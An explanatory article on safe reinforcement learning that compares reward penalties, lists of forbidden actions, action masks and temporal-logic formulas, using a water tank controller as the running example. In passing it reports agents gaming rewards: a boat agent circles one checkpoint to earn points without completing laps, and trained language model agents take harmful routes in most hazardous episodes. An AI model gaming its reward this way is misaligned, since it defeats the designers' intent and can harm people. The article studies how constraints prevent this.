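# Stating safety constraints for reinforcement learning as logical formulas instead of lists of forbidden actions

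## How a reinforcement learning agent is trained and what a safety constraint adds

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many rounds, it shifts towards the actions that led to higher rewards. Researchers apply the method to robots, vehicles, games and, more recently, language models that operate other software.

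The reward covers what the designer wants more of. Most real tasks also have outcomes that must not happen, and an agent that learns by trial and error will try bad actions as well as good ones. Safe reinforcement learning is the field that addresses this problem. The crudest remedy is an action list, a fixed set of actions that the agent may never take. A logical formula can express more. Its meaning is fixed, so a machine can use it to work out whether an action is acceptable given the current state and what has happened so far.

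### The water tank

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses a small control problem that contains most of the difficulties. A hot water tank holds up to 100 litres. When its inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second; when the valve is closed, nothing flows in. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out per second. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on how full the tank is. The exact relationship is unknown, so the agent has to learn which filling levels use little energy.

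The agent must meet three requirements: the tank must never run dry, it must never overflow, and whenever the valve switches it must keep its new setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear. These requirements interact. If the agent opens the valve at 95 litres, it must leave it open for three seconds. Water flows in at up to 2 litres per second, so the level can reach 101 litres if nobody draws any. Opening the valve breaks no requirement immediately, but from then on the agent can no longer be sure of meeting all three.

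### The learning loop

Each round of the loop lasts one second in this example. The agent reads the water level and the valve setting, which together make up the state, and chooses to open or close the valve. The water level then changes, partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward, such as the negative of the energy the heater just used. The agent's policy assigns to each state an action or a probability for each action, and training adjusts this policy.

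The standard mathematical description of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states S, a starting state s₀, a set of actions A, a transition function P and a reward function R. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that move. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in state s. The agent tries to maximise the expected return J(π), the average over possible runs of

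r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. So does a punishment.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For the tank, the water level and valve setting are enough to predict the next water level, but not to check the three-second rule, which depends on when the valve last switched. A state description can therefore be good enough for learning and still leave out information needed to check a requirement.

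### Why a penalty is not a constraint

The easiest way to teach an agent to avoid a danger is to subtract from its reward when the danger occurs. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments, illustrates the problem with this method through the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving maximizes the reward, and a competent agent will learn to drive that way.

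The same calculation applies to the tank. Suppose that keeping the water near the brim saves energy worth 2 units of reward a day but causes an overflow one day in a hundred. A penalty of 100 per overflow then subtracts an average of 1 unit a day. The agent still gains 1 unit a day on average by keeping the water near the brim, even though this floods the floor three or four times a year.

A constraint sorts policies into admissible and inadmissible before any comparison of rewards, and no amount of saved energy buys an inadmissible policy back in. Write J_C(π) for the expected total cost of a policy, with a cost of 1 for every step that breaks a requirement. The two problems are then:

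- penalty: maximise J(π) − c · J_C(π), for some fixed weight c
- constraint: maximise J(π) among the policies with J_C(π) ≤ d, for some limit d

With d = 0, only policies that break the requirement with probability zero remain. A logical formula also separates allowed policies from disallowed ones, but is more expressive.

Raising the penalty c does not always make the agent safe. In the tank calculation, any c above 200 makes the expected penalty exceed the savings. But the designer had to know the savings and the overflow rate to work that out, and the agent was supposed to discover both. Some training methods also cancel the increase. GRPO, a common method for language models, scores several attempts at the same task by subtracting their average reward and dividing by their spread. In a group of eight attempts with one disaster, the disaster's score stays near −2.6 whether the penalty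 is 100 or 1,000. In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained language model agents on harmless requests in which a hidden fact occasionally made the direct route harmful. After GRPO training, one model caused harm in 86% of the hazardous episodes on one benchmark, up from 31% before training. Most hazardous episodes still ended in a violation when the negative rewards were multiplied by four or eight. The result is specific to methods that rescale rewards in this way. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that with raw rewards, a larger penalty could make the harmful route score worse than the safe one.

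A penalty that does dominate causes the opposite failure. If only overflow is penalised, the agent's surest way to avoid the penalty is to leave the valve shut. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, call this the inaction trap. When they trained agents on a penalty with no reward for completing the task, success fell to zero in every run, because an agent that does nothing breaks no rule. They also make the best case for penalties. When they combined the penalty with a reward for the outcome, a credit for each compliant action and a few demonstrations of compliant behaviour, harmful actions on a benchmark of real shell commands fell from 3.7 to 0.7 per episode. Task success stayed about the same, at only around 10%. This improvement is large enough for some purposes, but a tank that must never overflow needs another approach.

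The range of penalty weights that keep an agent safe without stopping it from doing its task can be very small. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a goal while keeping a marker in view 90% of the time and staying off forbidden terrain 99% of the time. They tried seven weights for each penalty. Of the 49 combinations, two produced a policy that met both requirements and still did the task well. When they added a third requirement, not running out of energy, none of the 343 combinations produced a policy that met all three and did the task well.

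Sometimes no penalty weight gives the right answer. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example that can be checked by hand. The problem is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, with ε between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε, where the constraint is just met. Replacing the constraint with a penalty means minimising cos x + c · sin x instead, and no value of c puts the minimum at arcsin ε. If c is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x = 1 and the constraint fails. If c is above 1, it is at x = 0, where the constraint holds but cos x is at its largest.

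In constrained reinforcement learning, a right weight exists in theory under suitable conditions, but it is hard to find. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) tried 25 fixed weights on each of eight benchmark tasks and found that the best one depended heavily on the task and the cost limit. In one task, a simulated robot has to run fast without exceeding a speed limit. The fixed weight they selected for a cost limit of 25 produced an average cost of 0.5 and a return of about −2,600, with a very large spread between runs. A weight adjusted automatically during training produced a cost of 18.6 and a return of about 3,300.

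A stated limit also makes it easier for others to hold a system's designer accountable, because the limit is either met or not, and relaxing it visibly changes the problem. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but Ramirez and colleagues observe that it can pass for routine tuning. They do not object to all penalties. When a quantity is a preference, such as the tank's energy use, the designer wants to trade it off against other goals.

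### Propositions and temporal operators

A constraint must define exactly what counts as a violation. In logic, that definition is built from propositions, which are basic statements that are true or false at each step. Three are enough for now: *open* (the valve is open), *low* (the level is below 1 litre) and *high* (the level is above 99 litres). The labelling function L is the program or sensor that decides which propositions are true in the current state. It maps each state in S to a set of propositions, so L(s) = {*open*, *high*} when the tank is nearly full and the valve is open. Whether a formula holds depends only on the labels L produces. If the gauge sticks at 50 litres, a formula that forbids *low* and *high* will hold even if the tank overflows.

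Ordinary logic connects propositions within a single step. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which began as a tool for verifying computer systems, adds operators that reach across steps. The version that Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, set out has these:

| Operator | Symbol | Example | True when |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | ¬ | ¬*high* | the level is at most 99 litres |
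| and | ∧ | *open* ∧ *high* | the valve is open and the tank is nearly full |
| or | ∨ | *open* ∨ ¬*low* | the valve is open, or the level is not low, or both |
| next | X | X *open* | the valve is open one step from now |
| always | G | G ¬*high* | the level never goes above 99 litres, now or later |
| eventually | F | F *open* | the valve is open now or at some later step |
| until | U | ¬*open* U *low* | the valve stays closed until the level is low, and the level does become low |

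The useful formulas come from nesting operators. For example, ¬*low* ∨ X *open* is true at a step if the level is not low or the valve is open one step later. Putting "always" in front gives G(¬*low* ∨ X *open*), which means that whenever the level is low, the valve is open one step later. The order of nesting matters. For a pendulum that the agent must swing upright and keep there, Yang and colleagues write F G *up*, meaning that from some step on the pendulum is always up. G F *up* would also be true of a pendulum that keeps falling over, as long as it always comes up again.

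### Safety, liveness and finite-horizon properties

LTL formulas describe infinite runs, but an observer has only ever seen finitely many of an agent's steps. Whether those steps are enough to show that the agent satisfies or violates a formula depends on the kind of property the formula expresses.

A safety property is a requirement whose violations can always be detected after finitely many steps and cannot be undone by anything that follows. "Never overflow" is the simplest kind. The three-second rule is also a safety property, although it concerns a stretch of time. If the valve is open, then closed, then open again one second later, the run has broken the rule, whatever happens next. All three of the tank's requirements are safety properties.

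A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, so no finite run can refute it. For example, "the tank eventually reaches 60 litres" could still come true after the tank has stayed at 40 litres for a year. A shield, a component that blocks unsafe actions before they take effect, can enforce a safety property because there is always a last moment when intervening can still prevent a violation, but an "eventually" requirement with no deadline has no such moment.

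Some formulas combine safety and liveness. The formula ¬*open* U *low* fails at an identifiable step if the valve opens before the level is low, but if the valve stays closed and the level never gets low, no finite part of the run shows the failure. Every property of runs is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property, so a person checking a formula can ask which kind each part is.

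Finite-horizon properties, which can always be judged true or false after a fixed number of steps H, are the easiest to handle. For example, "the valve is open now and at the next step", written *open* ∧ X *open*, has H = 2. Adding a deadline to an "eventually" property makes it finite-horizon. "The tank reaches 60 litres within two minutes" is false if the tank has not reached that level when the two minutes are up. Putting "always" in front of a finite-horizon formula generally gives one that is no longer finite-horizon. Each breach of the three-second rule can be detected within seconds, but no finite run proves that the rule will hold forever.

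### Three strengths of guarantee

A logical formula does not enforce a safety constraint by itself. One method may use the formula to make violations impossible, while another uses the same formula only to discourage them. Describing an agent as "trained with a temporal logic constraint" therefore leaves out the most important fact, which is whether the agent can still violate the constraint. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) classifies methods by the strength of their safety guarantees.

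The weakest guarantee is a soft one, where training encourages safe behaviour but does not ensure it. Soft methods include reward penalties and formulas that a program has translated into rewards. Krasowski and colleagues also include training under a limit on expected cost, since the usual algorithms approach the limit only gradually and may overshoot it. The agent is free to try anything, so violations are likely early in training, and the finished policy can still fail in states unlike those it has seen. However, soft methods need no model of the environment, and they suit settings where mistakes do little harm, such as a simulated tank.

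Probabilistic guarantees limit the risk of a violation, for instance by ensuring that the chance of the tank overflowing on any given day is at most one in ten thousand. The methods behind them rely on a probabilistic model, often one that the agent builds from data as it runs. These methods will allow some unsafe actions. Probabilistic guarantees are the natural choice when disturbances have no firm upper bound, as with a water supply that occasionally surges by an unpredictable amount.

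A hard guarantee means no violations during training or use. Krasowski and colleagues reserve the term "provably safe" for methods that offer this. It requires a model of the environment that covers everything the real system might do that affects safety. The model can be coarse. For the tank, it needs only the bounds on inflow and outflow and can leave out the heater. But the guarantee depends on those bounds being correct. Opening the valve at 92 litres is safe if at most 2 litres per second come in, because three seconds later the level is at most 98. If the water pressure rises and the inflow reaches 3 litres per second, the same decision can end at 101. The proof is still valid, but it no longer applies to this tank because it assumes a lower inflow.

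## Deciding whether a list of forbidden actions is enough

An action list is the easiest constraint to write, and it works when the listed actions are harmful in every state. When the harm depends on the current state, the designer needs a state-action rule, a function that labels each pair of a state and an action as allowed or forbidden. When the harm also depends on earlier states and actions, the designer needs a history rule, which takes them into account as well.

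An action list is a state-action rule that forbids the same actions in every state, and a state-action rule is a history rule that forbids the same state-action pairs whatever the past. The reverse does not hold, as the water tank example proves.

### Four possible lists for the tank

The controller can hold the valve open or closed for the next second, so there are four possible lists of forbidden actions. Forbidding "open" keeps the valve closed, and a half-full tank runs dry in 50 seconds if people draw 1 litre per second. Forbidding "close" lets in at least as much water as goes out, so the tank overflows if people draw little enough for long enough. Forbidding both leaves the agent with no available action, and an empty list allows everything, including an overflow.

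A state-action rule can meet both level requirements by forbidding "open" at 98 litres or more and "close" at 1 litre or less. Below 98 litres, an open valve adds at most 2 litres in a second, so the level stays under 100. Above 1 litre, the tank loses at most 1 litre in a second with the valve closed, so it never runs dry. Where the rule forces the valve closed, the level cannot rise, and where it forces the valve open, the level cannot fall.

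A list of forbidden actions can express very few rules. With two actions, there are only four possible lists. If a rule can also depend on the level, rounded to whole litres, there are 101 levels and therefore 202 state-action pairs. Each pair can be allowed or forbidden, which gives 2²⁰², or about 6 × 10⁶⁰, possible rules based on the level alone. Most of these rules are useless, but none of the useful ones can be written as a list of forbidden actions.

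Practitioners call state-action rules "action masks". *Solving the Paint Shop Problem with Flexible Management of Multi-Lane Buffers* (2025), which trains a scheduler for a factory paint shop, defines a mask as a function that takes a state and an action and returns 1 if the action is admissible in that state and 0 otherwise. Some of its masks remove invalid moves and others force provably optimal ones, so masks are not always used for safety. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) points out that the standard theory usually assumes the same actions are available in every state; programmers added masks as a practical fix. When the mask can't be computed in advance, the usual approach is to penalise invalid actions, which brings all the difficulties of penalties.

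### When the past matters

The three-second rule is harder to express as a list of forbidden actions. Suppose the tank is at 50 litres with the valve closed. The agent may open the valve if it closed ten seconds ago, but not if it closed one second ago. The state is the same in both cases, so a state-action rule must either allow opening the valve in both, which permits a violation, or forbid it in both, which blocks a harmless action.

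A rule based only on the water level cannot enforce the three-second requirement, even if the designer accepts some blocked harmless actions in exchange for simplicity. If the rule allows both actions at some level, the agent can flip the valve every second while the level stays the same. The rule must therefore allow exactly one action at each level. That action must be "open" at 1 litre and "close" at 99 litres, so somewhere in between the rule requires "open" at one level and "close" at the next level up. If the water rises from the lower of these levels to the upper, the valve closes. If someone then draws a litre, the valve can open again after only one second.

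A rule that also takes the valve setting into account can enforce the requirement by keeping the switching points apart, as thermostats do. For example, it can let a closed valve open only at 45 litres or below and an open valve close only at 55 litres or above. Filling those 10 litres takes at least five seconds and draining them takes at least ten, so the valve always keeps its setting long enough. Together with the two limits near the top and bottom of the tank, this state-action rule meets all three requirements. But it also prevents the agent from ever holding the level between 60 and 70 litres, which the requirements allow, even if the agent has learned that heating is cheapest there.

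### Turning a formula into an automaton

Histories can be arbitrarily long, so no finite table covers them all. Rules that depend on history are still practical because most need only a little memory. An automaton, a small machine that reads the run step by step, stores that memory as its current state.

Alshiekh and colleagues give a compact example. A robot moves around a nine-by-nine grid that contains four bombs, and it must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. If *bomb* is true whenever the robot is on a bomb, the requirement can be written as

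G(¬*bomb* ∨ X(¬*bomb* ∨ X ¬*bomb*))

At every step, the robot is off the bombs now, or at the next step, or at the one after that.

One way to build the automaton is to work out, after each step, what the rest of the run still has to satisfy. Call the whole formula φ. If the robot is off the bombs, only φ remains. If it is on a bomb, φ remains and the robot must also be off the bombs at one of the next two steps. After a second consecutive step on a bomb, it must be off at the very next step. After a third, nothing can repair the run. These four situations are the states of the automaton:

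| State | What the rest of the run must satisfy | Next state if off the bombs | Next state if on a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | φ | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | φ ∧ (¬*bomb* ∨ X ¬*bomb*) | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | φ ∧ ¬*bomb* | 0 | error |
| error | impossible | error | error |

Suppose the robot is off a bomb for one step, on a bomb for two, off for one and on for three. The automaton starts in state 0 and passes through states 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 and error. To enforce the requirement, a history rule has to forbid every action in state 2 that would leave the robot on a bomb.

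The three-second rule needs six states besides the error state: the valve has been open for one second, for two, or for three or more, and likewise for closed. A requirement about single steps, such as "the level never exceeds 99 litres", needs only one state and the error state, as Alshiekh and colleagues note. The designer can therefore conclude that checking a requirement takes no memory if its smallest automaton has one state besides the error state. Deciding which actions will lead to a violation later is a separate problem that requires a model of the environment.

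Some short formulas need very large automata. "The valve is never open at two moments exactly 20 seconds apart" can be written as a one-line formula, but its automaton has to keep track of whether the valve was open in each of the last 20 seconds, which gives 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations. In the worst case, the automaton's size grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length, according to Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues in *Pure-Past Action Masking*.

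Automata can also express some requirements that LTL cannot. For example, an automaton with two states and an error state can check that the valve is open only at even-numbered seconds, but no LTL formula over the proposition *open* can. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) therefore defines its safety requirements by automata that recognise bad prefixes, which are finite runs that violate the requirement however they continue. Every LTL safety property has such an automaton.

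Finite automata cannot check every constraint either. Checking "The valve has never been open for more seconds in total than it has been closed" requires a counter with no upper bound, which a machine with finitely many states cannot store. In *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) use finite automata in their experiments but note that their framework could also work with pushdown automata, which have an unlimited stack as memory.

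### Adding the memory to the state

The designer can run the automaton alongside the environment and add the automaton's state to the agent's. Goodall and Belardinelli define a combined state as a pair (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state. Action a leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with the usual probability P(s′ | s, a), where q′ is the automaton's next state after reading the labels L(s′) in state q. A combined state is unsafe if its automaton part is the error state. The bomb requirement then becomes "never enter an unsafe combined state", which can be checked from the current combined state alone.

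For the tank, this turns 202 states into 606, because each of the 101 levels can now occur with any of six automaton states. "50 litres, closed for one second" and "50 litres, closed for three seconds or more" are now different states, so a state-action rule can forbid opening in one and allow it in the other. History rules can therefore express more than state-action rules only if the description of the state is fixed. A designer whose training method accepts only state-action rules can still impose the three-second rule by adding a timer to what the agent observes.

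Varricchione and colleagues proved that an agent that learns on the combined states, choosing only among allowed actions, can find a policy as good as any that obeys the rule, including policies that use the entire history. Goodall and Belardinelli warn that for requirements more complex than conditions on single states, a policy that depends only on the original state, without the added memory, may miss the required level of safety or earn less reward than it could. For example, if a tank controller had no timer, "open" would sometimes work at 50 litres and sometimes not, and nothing in the controller's observations would explain the difference.

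Quint and colleagues tested adding the automaton's state to the agent's input on 12 simulated robot tasks with a limit on expected cost. Agents given this state accumulated less cost over training in 11 of the 12 tasks. In one task where a robot pushes a box, the accumulated cost fell from 54% of an unconstrained agent's cost to 6%. The automaton in these tasks tracked the distance to the nearest hazard, so some of the gain may have come from a convenient summary of the sensor readings rather than from memory.

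### One formula for each action

The formulas so far look forward from each step of a run. An agent choosing an action has only the past to go on, and Varricchione and colleagues write their rules accordingly. Each action has its own formula about the history, and the agent may take the action only if that formula is true. They use a past-time version of LTL with operators such as "yesterday" (Y), meaning one step ago, and "since". For the tank, they allow "open" when

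level ≤ 93 ∧ (*closed* → Y *closed* ∧ Y Y *closed*)

where the arrow means "if … then". The level must be at most 93 litres, and if the valve is closed now, it must also have been closed one and two seconds ago. The formula for "close" is the mirror image, with a minimum of 4 litres.

Evaluating such a formula takes little work, however long the run, because the program needs only the current labels and one bit for each part of the formula, recording whether that part was true one step ago. At worst, these bits make the number of states grow as a single exponential in the length of the formulas. Given the same information, these formulas can restrict the agent in every way that a shield can. But Alechina (2023) points out in *Pure Past Action Masking*, a talk on the same work, that translating from one language to the other can produce very large formulas. Some requirements are more natural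 to write about the future and others about the past.

The tank formulas also show a risk of writing conditions for each action by hand. Suppose the agent opens the valve at 93 litres and the level is 94 a second later. The formula for "open" is false because the level is above 93, and the formula for "close" is false because the valve has been open for only a second. Read literally, the rule leaves the agent no action, although the theory assumes that at least one is always available. The limit of 93 should apply only when the valve is about to switch from closed to open, with a separate limit for keeping it open. A program that derives the conditions from a model of the tank would avoid this mistake, but it needs the model. Varricchione and colleagues recommend their method for cases where the requirement translates directly into conditions on actions, or where no model is available.

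One test of safety formulas used a simulated robot that serves snacks and drinks to four guests, some of them children. The robot must not give alcohol to a child or serve anyone a second drink or snack, but it cannot recognise children or remember whom it has served. The program that checks the formulas has this information and blocks the "serve" action when serving would break a rule, so the robot cannot break the rules. A comparison robot that received only extra rewards for obeying the rules broke them a median of 164.5 times and learned the task more slowly.

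In a second test, a boat earned points for passing checkpoints clockwise around a track. Without a mask, the agent learned to go back and forth over one checkpoint, which earned points but completed no laps. It learned to sail proper laps when formulas allowed each direction of travel only after the appropriate checkpoints.

### Whether logic adds anything except brevity

For finite systems, none of this requires logic. A state-action rule can be written as a table of which actions are allowed in each state, and so can a history rule once the state includes the automaton's memory. These rules can express more than a list of forbidden actions because they can depend on the state and the past, and a formula is one way to write them down.

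A table of every state and action can still be too long for anyone to write. If the state consists of 20 yes/no features and the agent has 10 actions, the table has 2²⁰ × 10 = 10,485,760 entries. A single line, such as "never open the valve when the level is high and the overflow pipe is blocked", fills in all of them, including those for states that nobody thought to list. A person who compiles a table from known dangerous states has to pick a default for the rest, while a formula applies to any state where its propositions have a truth value. The formula's verdict may be wrong in a state that its author never imagined, but a reviewer can look for such mistakes far more easily in one line than in ten million entries. A real tank's level is also continuous, so an exact table would be infinite, while "level ≤ 93" covers every value.

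How much shorter a formula is than a list depends on the language the formula is written in. Suppose an electrical circuit is live when an odd number of its 20 switches are up, and a repair robot must not touch it while it is live. In a language with an "exclusive or" operator, the condition fits on one line that names each switch once. If the language only allows cases joined by "or", where each case joins conditions on individual switches with "and", the shortest formula has 2¹⁹, or 524,288, cases.

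If a case left out one of the 20 switches, it would hold whether that switch was up or down. But flipping any switch changes whether the total is odd, so the case would wrongly include a circuit that is not live. Every case must therefore name all 20 switches and describe exactly one setting, so the list needs a separate case for each of the 524,288 settings with an odd number of switches up. *CNF Encodings of Parity* (2022) uses this flipping argument for the mirror-image form, an "and" of "or"s, and *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof for the "or" of "and"s.

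Almost every possible rule is too irregular to fit on a page in any notation. The number of possible tables with 10,485,760 yes/no entries has more than three million digits, but the number of texts of up to 1,000 characters, with 100 characters to choose from, has only about 2,000 digits. Formulas work well because the requirements people care about mostly depend on a few features in a regular way.

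### Forbidden and required action sequences

Some requirements concern only the order of the agent's own actions. Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, gives the example of a wheeled robot with a faulty motor drive that is more likely to break down after two right turns in a row. Whether the robot may turn right at a given square therefore depends on the route it took there. An action list would have to forbid right turns altogether.

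A component that Chen calls a supervisor reads the agent's actions and disables any that would complete a forbidden sequence. It often needs little memory. To stop a robot from oscillating between two squares, Chen forbids "up" followed directly by "down", and "right" followed directly by "left". The supervisor only has to remember whether the last action was "up", "right" or something else. It needs no model of the environment, because the agent's own choices determine whether the sequence occurs. Enforcing the tank's level limits does require a model, because the level also depends on how much water people draw.

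Blocking actions can interfere with learning. Many algorithms are guaranteed to find the best policy only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Under the rule against two right turns in a row, Chen's robot can still try every action, because it can reach each square by some route that leaves a right turn available. Under a different rule, which allows a move to the right only directly after two moves up, the robot can never move right from the lowest two rows of the grid, so it never learns the value of those moves. Chen gives an exact condition for when the agent can still learn the best policy for the original task, but checking it requires a known environment without randomness. That policy may include two right turns in a row, so the supervisor has to stay in place after training to enforce the rule.

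Raman, Shagrithaya and Bhatnagar (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints*, handle required sequences of actions as well as forbidden ones. Their simulated robot must collect three items in order and bring them back without making a U-turn, defined as two consecutive turns in the same direction. If it accidentally drops the first item while carrying all three, it must put down the other two and pick up all three again in order. One automaton tracks the forbidden turns. Another tracks progress through the required sequence, and any action other than the next required one leads to an error state. The agent learns a separate set of action values for each combination of automaton states. After 500,000 training episodes, it completed the task about 95% of the time while still taking occasional random actions, and every time without them.

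The accidental drop is an uncontrollable action, meaning that no supervisor can block it. Before training, a designer can check whether a rule is enforceable, which requires that no uncontrollable action can turn an allowed history into a forbidden one. Raman and colleagues describe two robots that pass items through a buffer with room for one. The first robot must deliver each item within five steps of picking it up. If it picks up an item while the buffer is full, and the second robot breaks down before emptying the buffer, the first robot cannot deliver in time. The supervisor cannot prevent the breakdown, so it has to enforce a stricter rule that allows the first robot to pick up an item only when the buffer is empty.

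Quint and colleagues tested sequence rules in Atari games. One rule forbade moving left, right, left, right (or the reverse), and another forbade four moves in the same direction. Before each move, the program checked whether the agent's preferred action would take the automaton into a violating state and, if so, tried the agent's next choice. The agent never broke a rule, because some allowed action always remained. In the game *Breakout*, an unconstrained agent broke the four-moves rule 13.6 times per 100 steps and scored 272. The constrained agent scored 302, but scores varied enough between runs that the difference may be due to chance.

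An agent trained with forbidden actions blocked may never learn to obey the rule by itself. When the blocks were removed after training, the agent broke the four-moves rule only 0.09 times per 100 steps in *Breakout*, but 14.6 times per 100 steps in *Space Invaders*. An agent trained without any constraint broke it less often in *Space Invaders*, at 10.9 times per 100 steps.

Automated planning, in which a program works out a whole course of action in advance, uses a similar construction. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) uses an extra fact to record how much of a forbidden sequence has appeared in the plan. The planner cannot use the last action of the sequence directly after all the others, but it can use that action elsewhere.

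### Requirements that no history rule can express

Whether a run breaks a history rule depends only on that run, from its start to the present. Monitors that protect computer systems work the same way, and Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* describes precisely what they can enforce. According to the summary in Basin et al. (2012), they can enforce only safety properties. This excludes any requirement, without a deadline, that something eventually happen, but includes access rules that depend on what a user has already done.

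A history rule also cannot express a limit on probability, such as "the tank overflows on at most one day in 10,000". An overflow today does not break this requirement, because the requirement describes the policy's behaviour over all possible runs. Goodall and Belardinelli combine the two kinds of requirement. An automaton defines what counts as a violation, and the policy must avoid violations with probability at least 1 − ε, where the designer chooses ε.

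Other requirements compare runs with each other. Suppose the tank's controller is connected to the house's security system, and a burglar who hears the valve must not be able to tell whether the alarm is armed. Showing a breach requires recordings of two days with identical water use, one with the alarm armed and one without, on which the valve behaves differently. Such requirements are called hyperproperties, a term that Clarkson and Schneider coined in 2008. The survey *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) explains that requirements on information flow, knowledge and robustness are often hyperproperties. The logic HyperLTL expresses many hyperproperties by adding "for all runs" and "for some run" to LTL, and *HypRL* (2025) trains agents on requirements written in it. Languages for stating an agent's goals also differ in what they can express, and *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification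 Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 of them.

### When a list is the better choice

A list of forbidden actions is the right choice for actions the agent never needs. If the tank's software also offers a command to disable the overflow alarm, the designer should remove that command from the agent's choices. A formula that allowed it under certain conditions would add ways to fail without any benefit. Before listing an action, the designer can look for a state in which the agent would need it. Such states are easy to find for "open" and "close", so these actions do not belong on the list.

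Lists are also the better choice when the designer cannot trust the sensors. A rule that forbids opening above 93 litres fails if the gauge does, but a list doesn't depend on the gauge. A list also doesn't require a model of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for an approximate model the main downside of their own method, and argue that it is unavoidable whenever the allowed actions depend on the state. Without such a model, a list may be the only constraint with a hard guarantee, though it guarantees only that the agent never takes the listed actions.

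A list is easy to audit because a reviewer can read ten forbidden commands in a minute and confirm that the software has removed them. To audit a formula, the reviewer also has to examine the labelling function and every sensor behind it. With a list, the reviewer mainly needs to check whether the agent can cause the same harm with the remaining actions. For example, removing the command that disables an alarm achieves little if the agent can cut the alarm's power. A designer can also use a list for commands the agent never needs and a formula for the rest, so that the list still holds if the formula's sensors fail.

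Sometimes changing the actions removes the need for a more complex rule. Suppose the tank's software also offers "open for three seconds" and "close for three seconds". A list that forbids the two one-second actions then enforces the three-second rule without a timer. The level requirements still depend on the gauge, but a rule based on the level alone now meets them by forbidding opening above 93 litres and closing below 4. However, the agent can then change the valve only once every three seconds.

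## Writing the formula and checking that it says what was meant

A formula can express requirements that a list of forbidden actions cannot, but it also gives its author more ways to be wrong. A program that enforces formulas will enforce a mistaken one as reliably as a correct one. The following procedure catches many mistakes before training starts:

1. Choose propositions that the system can observe.
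2. Write the formula, with one line for each requirement.
3. Classify each line as safety or liveness by asking what recording would prove a breach.
4. Decide which of a handful of example runs should be allowed, then compare these decisions with the formula's verdicts.
5. Have a program check that at least one run satisfies the formula and at least one run breaks it.

### The tank formula line by line

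Alshiekh and colleagues write the water tank's requirements as four lines, all of which must hold:

- G(level > 0)
- G(level < 100)
- G((*open* ∧ X *close*) → (XX *close* ∧ XXX *close*))
- G((*close* ∧ X *open*) → (XX *open* ∧ XXX *open*))

The first two lines keep the level strictly between 0 and 100 litres. The upper bound uses "<" rather than "≤" because the tank holds only 100 litres. Any excess runs onto the floor and the gauge never reads more than 100, so G(level ≤ 100) would stay true even while the tank overflowed.

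These lines use the exact level, but the automaton that Alshiekh and colleagues build from them receives only three labels: below 1 litre, from 1 to 99, and above 99. The two versions agree if the gauge reports whole litres, because the smallest whole number above 0 is 1 and the largest below 100 is 99. If the level is continuous, 99.5 litres satisfies the formula but gets the same label as a full tank, so a program that receives only the labels must treat both levels as breaches or neither.

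Treating both as breaches is the safe choice, and it fits the limits in the published example. There, the agent cannot open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, so three seconds of inflow cannot take it past 99. The formula as written would let the agent open the valve at any level below 94. The difference is harmless here, but a reviewer who reads only the formula checks a slightly different rule from the one the machine enforces.

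The last two lines express the three-second rule, and the number of "next" operators is easy to get wrong. Suppose the valve is open at step 0 and closed at step 1. Then X *close* refers to step 1, XX *close* to step 2 and XXX *close* to step 3. The valve must stay closed for steps 1, 2 and 3, three seconds in all. Step 1 is already part of the condition to the left of the arrow, so only steps 2 and 3 appear on the right.

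An author might leave out the XXX term after miscounting. Another might leave out the XX term, believing that XXX *close* means "closed for the next three steps". It means only "closed three steps from now". Four example runs expose both mistakes:

| Run | Should be allowed? | Published formula | Without the XXX terms | Without the XX terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open for 3 seconds, closed for 3, and so on | yes | true | true | true |
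| open for 1 second, closed for 2, then open for good | no | false | true | false |
| switches every second | no | false | false | true |
| never switches | yes | true | true | true |

Without the XX terms, a valve could switch every second forever and still satisfy the formula. Whenever it is open at one step and closed at the next, it is also closed three steps after the first, which is all the formula requires.

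The published formula still has problems at both ends of a run. It places no condition on what happened before the first step, so a controller that restarts one second after closing the valve may open it again immediately. Training runs are finite, and the version of LTL for finite runs usually makes "next" false at the last step. A valve that switches in the last two seconds therefore breaks the formula, although nothing has gone wrong. An operator called "weak next", which is true at the last step, removes this false alarm.

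### Checks that a program can do

All four lines are safety properties, because a breach of any of them can be proved from at most four consecutive steps. Alshiekh and colleagues note that known algorithms can decide whether an LTL formula is a safety property, so someone writing a longer formula need not rely on judgement.

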